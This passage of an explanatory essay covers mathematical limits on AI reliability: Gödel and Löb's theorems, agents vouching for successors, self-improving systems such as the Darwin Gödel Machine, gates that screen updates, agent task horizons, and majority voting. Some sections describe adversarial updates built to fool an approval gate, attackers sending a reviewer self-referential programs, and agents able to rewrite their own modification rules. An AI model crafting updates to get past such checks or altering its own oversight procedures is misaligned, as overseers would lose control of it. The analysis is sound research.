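2. Checking a proof is mechanical, and arithmetic can describe any mechanical calculation. "Some number encodes a proof in F of statement number s" is therefore itself a statement about numbers.
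3. Some formulas have a blank for a number. Let B be the formula "Formula number x, with x in its blank, has no proof in F", where x marks the blank, and let b be B's own number. G is B with b in the blank: "Formula number b, with b in its blank, has no proof in F." Formula number b with b in its blank is G itself.

If F proved G, some number would encode the proof. F could confirm this by calculation and so prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, so G is true. To disprove G, F would have to prove that some number encodes a proof of G, even though F can show for each particular number that it does not. Consistency alone does not rule this out, so Rosser used a slightly different sentence that a consistent F can neither prove nor disprove.

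The second theorem follows because most of this reasoning can be formalized in F. If F includes slightly more arithmetic, it proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

A formal system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. Likewise, an airline learns little by asking its refund agent whether the agent is reliable, because a faulty agent may also say yes. Evidence has to come from outside the system, for example from a stronger formal system or long experience.

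### The argument that minds exceed machines

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that no machine can equal a human mind. If someone presents a machine that supposedly matches Lucas in mathematics, the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system F. Lucas can construct the Gödel sentence G for F and see that it is true, but the machine cannot prove it. He can do the same for any other machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

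The weak step in Lucas's argument is his claim to "see" that G is true. In 1960 Hilary Putnam had pointed out, in reply to a similar argument, that a person can prove only "if F is consistent, then G", which F proves as well. To conclude G, the person has to know that F is consistent. The logician Solomon Feferman and others raised the same objection against Penrose. Nobody knows that a system as complicated as a mathematician's whole ability is consistent, and experts have misjudged much simpler systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system from which Gottlob Frege had hoped to derive arithmetic.

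Penrose's 1994 book contains a version of the argument meant to avoid the difficulty. Suppose a mathematician is equivalent to F. She is convinced that her reasoning is sound, so she concludes that F is sound, and that it stays sound if "I am F" is added as an axiom. The Gödel sentence of this larger system must then be true. But she has derived that sentence from "I am F", so the larger system should derive it too, which is impossible. Penrose infers that she is not F. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the mistake is her certainty that her own reasoning is sound, which leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine.

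C. H. Whiteley had given a simpler reply to Lucas in 1962, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that doesn't make them better reasoners than he is.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a more limited theorem. No AI system can have all three of these properties:

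- It is accurate, meaning that it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain.
- A group of people trust it, meaning that they assume it is accurate, whatever their reasons.
- It reasons at human level, meaning that whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system solves that problem with a probability above zero.

Suppose a system A reads a program and always finishes, outputting "stops", "does not stop" or "don't know". The proof uses a program C, built like D in the halting proof. C runs A on C's own text, loops forever if A outputs "stops", and stops otherwise.

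Both definite answers would be wrong, so an accurate A has to abstain, and then C stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove that C stops, and so solve a problem that A cannot.

If A might run forever, C might too. For this case, Panigrahy and Sharan use a new program that takes as input a program P and a supposed record of A's run on P. The new program first checks the record, which always finishes. If the record is genuine and shows A certifying that P always stops, the new program runs P on the same input and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, the new program always stops. But A can never certify this, because if the new program were given itself and the record of that certification as input, it would have to return something different from its own output.

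Like Lucas's argument, this proof depends on an assumption about the machine. Panigrahy and Sharan state theirs openly and don't claim that people can outdo every AI system. But their definitions count a person's solution as provably correct even if it assumes that A is accurate. A can also establish that, if A is accurate, C stops. If A is inaccurate, the person's "proof" may lead to a false conclusion. When A always finishes, nobody needs to trust it, because anyone, including a second AI system, can run C and watch it stop.

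A human judge can end up in the same position. Suppose a program pays a refund unless the airline's auditor predicts that it will. Whether she predicts payment or no payment, she will be wrong, so she can avoid a mistake only by abstaining. A colleague who trusts her never to make a mistake can infer that she will abstain and safely predict payment. He can do this without reasoning better than she does because his prediction doesn't affect whether the program pays.

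Panigrahy and Sharan also cover systems whose answers involve randomness and may sometimes be wrong. They call a system calibrated if, whenever it outputs "halts" for a program with a probability p above zero, the program halts with a probability within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". Their test program repeatedly runs the system on the program's own text to find out whether p is above or below one half. The program loops forever if p seems to be above one half and stops if p seems to be below. The sampling is right at least 99% of the time when p differs from one half.

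- If p is above 0.5, the program halts at most 1% of the time, but calibration requires over 25%.
- If p is exactly 0.5, the sampling rarely comes to an end, so the program halts at most 10% of the time, but calibration requires at least 25%.
- If p is below 0.5 but above 0, the program halts at least 99% of the time, but calibration allows less than 75%.

This leaves only p = 0, so the system never outputs "halts", although the program halts with a probability of at least 0.99. The definition would still let the system output "does not halt" in up to about a quarter of its runs, so the theorem's conclusion that it always abstains doesn't quite follow. The definition is also stricter than ordinary calibration, which concerns averages over many cases. For example, a weather forecaster can misjudge one strange day and still be well calibrated.

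The problem remains even if A only has to say whether a program stops within a fixed number of steps. For any number of steps T, there is a program that does not stop within T steps if A is accurate. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop in that time, but A has to abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. If T is 10¹² and A runs a billion steps a second, A would need almost 17 minutes to reach the answer.

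All these programs consult the judge about themselves and then do the opposite, which no ordinary refund request does. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of other problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that such self-reference may come up once systems are general-purpose. For example, an attacker might send an AI code reviewer a program that calls the reviewer. As with the halting checker, training the reviewer on that one program would not solve the problem. But the reviewer can refuse programs that call it, with very little loss to the airline. The theorem sets no minimum rate of error or abstention in ordinary use.

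### Why an agent cannot vouch for its successor

A harder case is an AI system that builds or approves its own replacement. In 1955, Martin Löb proved that if F proves "if F proves X, then X is true", then F proves X.

This follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose F proves "if F proves X, then X", and add the negation of X to F as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that F does not prove X. F fails to prove X exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. It must therefore be inconsistent, so F proves X.

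Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in F that it is safe, and considers building a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whenever F proves an action safe, the action really is safe. If F proved this for every action, by Löb's theorem F would prove that every action is safe, including paying out everything in the airline's account. So the agent could approve only a successor whose actions it had already checked, which defeats the purpose of building a better one.

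Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013. Their announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, introduces "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. The obstacle applies even to an agent whose goal is to remain unchanged. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that, even before any modification, the agent cannot affirm that its own reasoning is sound.

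The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem for any reasoner that can form self-referential sentences and meets three conditions: it believes what follows from its beliefs, believes every theorem of its logic, and believes that it has the beliefs it has. As a result, many standard models of knowledge and belief in game theory and computer science become inconsistent. This supports Chalmers's reply to Penrose, since an ideal human reasoner would meet the same conditions.

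The obstacle arises only when the agent accepts an action solely because its successor will have proved the action safe. The airline's refund cap avoids this because a proof about the cap covers every later version of the agent, however that version reasons. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* similarly suggests restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

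### Trust without full proof

One way around Löb's theorem is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, and so on up to T₁₀. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, but an agent that uses T₀ cannot approve any successor, so the chain ends after ten replacements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also presented two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify the next and no agent's theory falls below a chosen strength. Neither approach lets an agent prove that a theory stronger than its own is consistent, because the consistency of its own theory would follow.

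Another way is to replace proof with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can know its own probabilities almost exactly. Whenever its probability for a statement lies strictly between two fractions, the system is certain that it does.

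Statement L is "the system's probability for L is below 0.5". If that probability were below 0.5, the system would be certain of L, so the probability would be 1. If it were above 0.5, the system would be certain that L is false, so the probability would be 0. It must therefore be exactly 0.5. The system can be certain that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but not that it equals 0.5, and this tiny uncertainty prevents the contradiction. Christiano and colleagues proved that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but no algorithm can compute it.

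Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a computable alternative, logical induction, in 2016. Their algorithm treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day it sets prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They proved that the algorithm comes to trust its later judgments. Given only that it will later assign a statement a probability above 90%, it now assigns that statement a probability of about 90% or more. But this guarantee holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

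Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises its expected payoff would want to modify itself. One of their theorems assumes that the agent chooses a policy for every situation in a single decision, and that payoffs depend only on behaviour. A policy that involves self-modification is then worth the same as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything at once never has to trust a later decision.

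Real agents have to decide as they go, and their decisions may not fit together. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it chose, and then presses again. It receives $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red each time, it will press red twice and get $5 instead of $10. The theorem for agents that decide step by step excludes such cases with an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". They also try more limited assumptions, but describe their results as sketches that are far from giving practical advice.

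*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a weaker requirement, under which a self-improving system needs only approximate trust in its successor over a limited period. This is closer to how an airline would decide whether to install a new version of its agent, but the paper does not specify how much error is acceptable or who measures it.

### Changing on proof or on test results

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The machine starts with a program for its task and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and a utility function, which scores how well it does. The second program searches for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. Continuing includes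 the chance of finding something better later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative.

This guarantee assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove. If the replacement will also act on proofs, the machine has to show that those proofs will lead to good actions, and Löb's theorem is again an obstacle. The axioms about the environment may also be wrong. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistics, because both start from assumed probabilities. The objection holds for most claims about customers, but less so for a claim that a program never divides by zero.

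A machine that changes itself only when it can prove the change is useful also misses improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that when performance depends on unlimited program behaviour, any sound system of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. Schmidhuber argues that people can't do much without such a proof either, but engineers often adopt changes because they worked in a trial.

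In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that works this way. It starts with one coding agent, a fixed language model with software around it. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent studies its own test results, proposes a change and rewrites its software. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still run and edit code.

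After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on the SWE-bench benchmark had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that lineage early. Some of the gains carried over to other tests. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its development, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

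Test scores can also overstate how well the selected agent performs. In a separate run on Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during development but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Such a drop is likely when a system tries many candidates and keeps the one that did best on a small set of tasks.

Moser and colleagues prove that no gate, meaning a program that screens arbitrary updates, can always finish, accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. Their proof uses an update that, much like C, consults the gate and then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Hiding the gate's code makes such an update harder for an attacker to find, but the update still exists. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person, though the auditor's case suggests that a person would also fail if an update could predict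 her verdict.

If testing time and the number of proposals are limited, a gate can be correct, but only about the score that the tests measure. Suppose a refund agent handles all ten kinds of request correctly but takes over a minute for each, and the nightly test allows one minute, so it scores 0. Each night, an update makes it fast on one kind of request and unable to handle another. After five nights it scores 5 but can handle only five kinds of request. Moser and colleagues use this example to show that every accepted update can make a system worse without any self-reference or deception. They recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss here.

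Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolation with strict time limits and recorded every change. The agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. By contrast, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). An airline that used such a system could still prevent it from changing the refund cap.

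## Completing long tasks with parts that make errors

Even an agent that never changes its own code makes occasional mistakes, and a long task has many steps where it can make one. If every step must be right, the chance of success shrinks with the number of steps, just as the refund agent's chance of a faultless record shrank with the number of requests. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. For a million steps, the probability has more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point, so the agent will in effect never finish.

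This calculation assumes that errors are independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that without this assumption, the chance of getting all 100 steps right when each is 99% reliable can be anywhere from 0% to 99%. Suppose the refund agent loads the wrong fare table on one day in a hundred, gets all 100 steps wrong that day and makes no other mistakes. Each step is right 99% of the time, and 99% of days are free of errors. If the agent instead made exactly one error every day, equally likely at any step, each step would still be right 99% of the time, but no day would be free of errors.

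The calculation also assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. If it notices and corrects nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% per step, and 1,000 steps succeed as often as 100 did before. The agent would still almost certainly fail at a task of a million steps. To complete such a task half the time, it could leave only about seven errors uncorrected in every ten million steps.

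### Half-lives for AI agents

Researchers usually measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, since agents can divide the same task into steps in different ways. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people on software and research tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each agent's success rate. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. It was about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not its running time, which is usually shorter than a person's. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of time horizons partly to agents getting better at adapting to their mistakes.

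Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If it stays constant, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and its probability of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of it and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

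People did not fit the pattern. They completed about half of the tasks at 1.5 hours and still over 20% at 12 hours. With a constant hazard, they would have completed only 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which does not fit his own rule that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve may combine people of different ability.

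In February 2026 he withdrew the hypothesis for AI agents too. Hamilton (2026) had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. He concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get.

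The value of k matters a great deal to anyone who needs high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a constant hazard (k = 1), its 80% horizon is 5.2 hours and its 99% horizon is 14 minutes. With k = 0.6, those horizons fall to 2.4 hours and 50 seconds.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The model's 80% horizon was about 3 hours, which is at most 19% of its 50% horizon and well below the 32% that a constant hazard would give. Progress was still fast, since the median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours.

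The 99% horizon remains largely unknown. The log-logistic curve, which METR uses, fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times higher than the Weibull does. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks. An airline that requires 99% reliability therefore has to measure reliability on its own requests.

### What repeated runs reveal

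A falling curve of this kind may be weak evidence of what happens inside a task. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. The agent completes 72% of the one-hour tasks. If one constant hazard applied to the whole set, it would complete 4% of the ten-hour tasks, but it completes 25%, nearly all of them easy ones. Anyone who looked only at the combined curve would wrongly conclude that the hazard falls as the agent works.

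Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves how far it goes. Let h be the 50% horizon in METR's curve:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

If tasks may differ in difficulty, this curve is compatible with any Weibull shape k within a task that is at least β. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Claude Mythos Preview, β is below 1, so the hazard within a task may be falling, constant or rising. Data from more tasks would make the curve more precise but would not show which.

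Under some assumptions, running the same task twice can show whether the hazard within it is constant, rising or falling. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice is as likely as succeeding once at a task of the same difficulty and twice the length. In the example, the agent succeeds in both of two runs on 12.5% of the ten-hour tasks, and in a single run on 12.5% of the twenty-hour tasks. If the hazard rises within a task, doubling the length lowers the success rate more than requiring a second success does, so the first figure is higher than the second. If the hazard falls, the first figure is lower. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed equals the chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds, so researchers can estimate k.

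METR's repeated runs of each task show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% would give the same result six times in a row.

Zhao reanalysed two releases of these data and found no model for which the 95% interval showed a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in the older release, the intervals indicated that the hazard rises during a task. In the newer release, the result depended on which data he included. Nine of the ten most capable models showed a rising hazard when he used all pairs of runs, three of five when he used only pairs from separate batches, and none of ten when he used only tasks that people had been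 timed on.

The analysis assumes that runs of a task are independent, that the distribution of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that a long task is like a short one continued. Zhao acknowledges that the data cannot verify these assumptions. Even if the estimates of k are right, the cause may be that a task's difficulty grows faster than the time people need for it, rather than that agents tire or accumulate errors. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to stop the same task at several lengths and run each version repeatedly. So far, the evidence does not establish either a constant or a falling hazard within tasks.

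On other tasks too, the time a person needs is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent takes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, in 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes to 52.1% on tasks of 2 hours or more. But the average score for editing code, with credit for partial completion, fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while the score for processing documents fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while a software task that takes a person as long may need 15 to 25.

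Khanal and colleagues claim that success declines faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors were independent, but their own figures mostly contradict this. They expect a model's success rate on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes to be the fourth power of its rate on the shortest tasks, and only two of the ten models did worse than that. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of the shortest tasks and 79.8% of the longest, which are at least 24 times as long. With a constant chance of failure per minute, it would have succeeded on at most 17% of the longest tasks.

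They also report that GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first part of a task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% of runs on the longest. They take this as a sign that one error leads to others. It could equally mean that the longest tasks are harder from the start.

### Majority votes between noisy parts

A system can complete a long task by correcting errors as well as by using better parts. Hamilton compares this to large, long-lived animals, which have many cells where cancer can start and have probably evolved better ways of correcting errors. Engineers can add error correction by using several copies of a part and comparing their results.

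In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed that this can work even if the part that compares the copies also makes mistakes. Take a gate that receives three copies of a signal, each 0 or 1, and outputs the value that at least two of them share. With probability ε, it outputs the opposite by mistake. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then at least two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is 3p² − 2p³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate errs:

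p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

Three such outputs, from separate gates with separate inputs, feed a gate in the next stage, and so on. To see what happens over many stages, let d = 1/2 − p be the margin by which a copy does better than a coin toss. Substituting this into the formula gives

d′ = (1 − 2ε)(3d/2 − 2d³)

When d is small, d³ is negligible and each stage multiplies the margin by 3(1 − 2ε)/2. This factor is above 1 exactly when ε is below 1/6. Below that threshold, a small margin grows until d² = 3/4 − 1/(2(1 − 2ε)). Above it, every margin shrinks towards zero and the signal is lost.

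With ε = 1%, the error rate settles at 1.03%, whether the signal passes through ten stages or a million. With ε = 20%, each stage removes at least a tenth of the signal's margin above 50% accuracy. After 50 stages, even a signal that started without errors is right at most 50.3% of the time.

So errors don't have to compound if the parts are good enough and their failures are independent. The threshold of 1/6 applies to gates with three inputs, and gates with more inputs tolerate more noise. But adding stages cannot reduce the final error rate below ε, because nothing corrects the last gate.

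### A million moves without an error

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle shows how errors accumulate in language models and how voting can remove them. A player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as storage, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks and 1,048,575 for twenty.

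In 2025 researchers at Apple asked reasoning models to write out the whole solution. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero. The drop is steeper than a constant error rate of one in a thousand moves would cause, since the models would then still succeed 77% of the time with eight disks. One possible reason is that every move adds to the text the model has to process, which makes later moves less reliable.

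Meyerson and colleagues built MAKER, a system that avoids long replies. Each call to a language model includes the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns one move and the resulting position. Other software then starts a new call from that position, so no call has to process the text of earlier steps.

For each step, MAKER collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. Suppose an answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k, and swap the right and wrong votes. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead by k. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the new one. Since this is true of every such pair, the odds that the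 vote chooses correctly are also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. The probability of getting all s steps right is therefore

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s)

If each answer is right 99% of the time, a lead of 3 gives odds of 970,299 to 1 that the vote picks the right one. That is still about one wrong decision in a million steps, and the 20-disk puzzle takes about a million steps, so the system solves it only 34% of the time. With a lead of 4, the odds are 96 million to 1 and the system succeeds 98.9% of the time, using about 4.1 votes per step on average. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

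The steps have to be small. If each call returned 100 moves, two calls would agree on all of them less often, and the expected cost would be 2.7 times as high. With 1,000 moves per call, the expected cost would be about 23,000 times as high.

For the test, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that made about one error in a thousand steps when its answers were short. With a lead of 3, MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move. It also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

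This was a single success on a puzzle that a few lines of ordinary code can solve. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the test shows that models can carry out a plan reliably but doesn't show whether they can find one. The success still disproves the claim that a system built from language models must fail on every task with a million dependent steps.

### When most copies prefer the wrong answer

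MAKER's formula holds only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one at any step. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time on all but ten of the million steps, and on those ten it gives the same wrong move 60% of the time. Those ten steps lower its average success rate per step by only 0.0006 percentage points, which few tests would detect.

On each of these ten steps, the model is now more likely to choose the wrong answer than the right one. With a single vote, it chooses correctly 40% of the time and gets all ten steps right about once in 9,500 attempts. If voting continues until one answer leads by 3 votes, the right answer wins 23% of the time, and all ten steps are right about once in 2.6 million attempts. With a required lead of 4, that falls to about once in 67 million. Requiring a larger lead makes success less likely because it more reliably selects the model's most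 likely answer, which on these steps is wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of such shared errors. In two runs of GPT-4.1-mini on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. But over the full million steps, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, especially when the software accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced shared errors, but this only helps when the errors come with a visible sign.

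Different programs do not necessarily fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. Several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance if their failures were independent. People tend to find the same cases difficult. Language models from different companies may also share training data, and a system may give them all the same prompt and documents. Any of these can lead to a common-cause failure, like the one in which Lean's kernel and the Nanoda checker missed the same error.

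*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested a vote among three different models. Each model read the European Chemicals Agency's pages on substances and listed their official hazard statements. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right. On seven substances with two or more statements, in ten runs each, GPT-5-mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller model, in 30 of 70. A majority vote on each statement failed in 1 of 70 runs.

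The vote was far better than the two weaker models but no better than GPT-5-mini alone. With only seven substances, Tunctürk and colleagues could not determine whether the vote or the best model is more reliable.

Qwen failed in all ten runs on three substances, which accounted for all 30 of its failures. Ten copies of Qwen would have voted unanimously for a wrong list on those substances. Gemini's seven failures all came from a fourth substance, so whenever Qwen or Gemini failed, the other two models outvoted it. If the two weaker models had failed independently from run to run, about three votes would have failed. The vote did better because they had trouble with different substances, which may not hold for a larger sample.

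A vote can also go wrong because of errors made before or after it. If an earlier agent retrieves the wrong page, all three models read it and may agree on a wrong list. The program that counts the votes can fail too, like von Neumann's last gate. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the counting program failed on 5% of requests, voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini. MAKER counts votes with ordinary code, which is unlikely to fail that often.

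A check that uses different information can correct errors that voting cannot. Aksu shows that a checker's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the share of right answers the checker passes divided by the share of wrong answers it passes. A checker that passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 19. On a step where the model is right 40% of the time, an accepted answer is right 93% of the time. A second, independent checker of the same quality raises this to 99.6%, and the system gets all ten difficult steps right about 96% of the time. The system has to generate new answers until both checkers accept one, which takes more computation. If the checkers tend to pass the wrong answers the model prefers, the benefit disappears.

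### Which tasks can be split into checkable steps

MAKER could divide its task so finely because the position of 20 disks on three pegs fits in one short line and contains everything the next call needs. Many tasks have no such summary. In research, for instance, a detail that seems unimportant in one document may turn out to matter after the agent has read ten more.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates how much information is lost when agents summarise their findings for each other. In records of research agents at work, there were 550 cases where a search returned exactly one result, and the agent mentioned that result in its next message in 57% of them. From a second set of records, the paper estimates that about one in sixteen instructions between agents is misunderstood. These figures imply that two levels of agents keep about 54% of the findings that a single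 agent would keep, and three levels about 29%.

The estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it counts a result as lost even if the agent rightly ignored it as irrelevant. The direction of the effect is more certain, since a summary can omit findings but can't recover those already omitted.

Splitting a task can still protect against errors. A mistake in a subordinate agent's working notes disappears when that agent finishes, unless the agent includes it in its summary. With two levels, 100 subordinate agents can each summarize 100 findings, so the top agent reads 100 summaries instead of 10,000 findings and has fewer chances to pick up a lasting error. In He's model, two or three levels work best for typical tasks.

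The compounding limit is therefore proved, but people can avoid it on tasks that divide into small steps, if each step can pass on everything the next one needs and a vote or check can identify the right answer. Some tasks can succeed even if some steps fail. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because several agents could solve them separately. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem and depends on what the agent has already tried.

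Programmers can also check their work while debugging by running tests after each repair. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 agents will have 50% horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. It puts the 90% horizon at hours or days, so such checks may extend the length of tasks agents can complete half the time much more than the length of tasks they can complete reliably.

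An airline could use these differences to decide which work to give its agents. Ten thousand ordinary refunds are separate short tasks, and an error in one doesn't affect the others. Rebooking every passenger after a storm is a long task, because each seat assigned limits the later choices. But a short list can record the remaining seats, and a simple program can check that no seat has two passengers and that every connection leaves enough time. Deciding what compensation to offer the passengers is harder to divide because each decision may set a precedent for the next, and no program can check whether customers will consider the decisions fair as a whole.

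## Keeping a system on course by feedback

After a storm, airports keep cancelling flights while the airline's agent is rebooking passengers. A plan that was right an hour ago may be wrong now, so the agent has to keep comparing the results with its goal and adjusting. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with such corrections, includes several proven limits on how well they can work.

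### A shower that responds late

Suppose a shower runs at 28°C and the woman under it wants 38°C. Every few seconds she feels the water and turns the tap. Her gain is how many degrees she adds for each degree missing. If the water responds before her next adjustment, a gain of 1 corrects the temperature in one turn, and a gain of 0.5 halves the error each time. With a gain above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to fix, so the error grows.

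Now suppose the water arrives one adjustment later. If eₜ is the number of degrees missing at adjustment t and g is the gain, then

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − g × eₜ₋₁

With a gain of 1, she feels 28°C twice and adds 10 degrees both times. The temperature then goes through 28, 28, 38, 48, 48 and 38 degrees, and repeats this cycle forever. With a higher gain, the swings grow. With a gain of 0.25, the water warms to 30.5, 33, 34.9 and 36.1 degrees and settles at 38 without overshooting. If the water arrives ten adjustments late, any gain above about 0.15 makes the swings grow, so she has to make very small corrections.

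Her corrections are negative feedback because they oppose the deviation. Positive feedback adds to a deviation, as when the airline's fare cuts caused cancellations that led to further cuts. A long delay can make negative feedback act like positive feedback, because the water may already be too hot when the extra heat arrives.

### Good systems from poor parts

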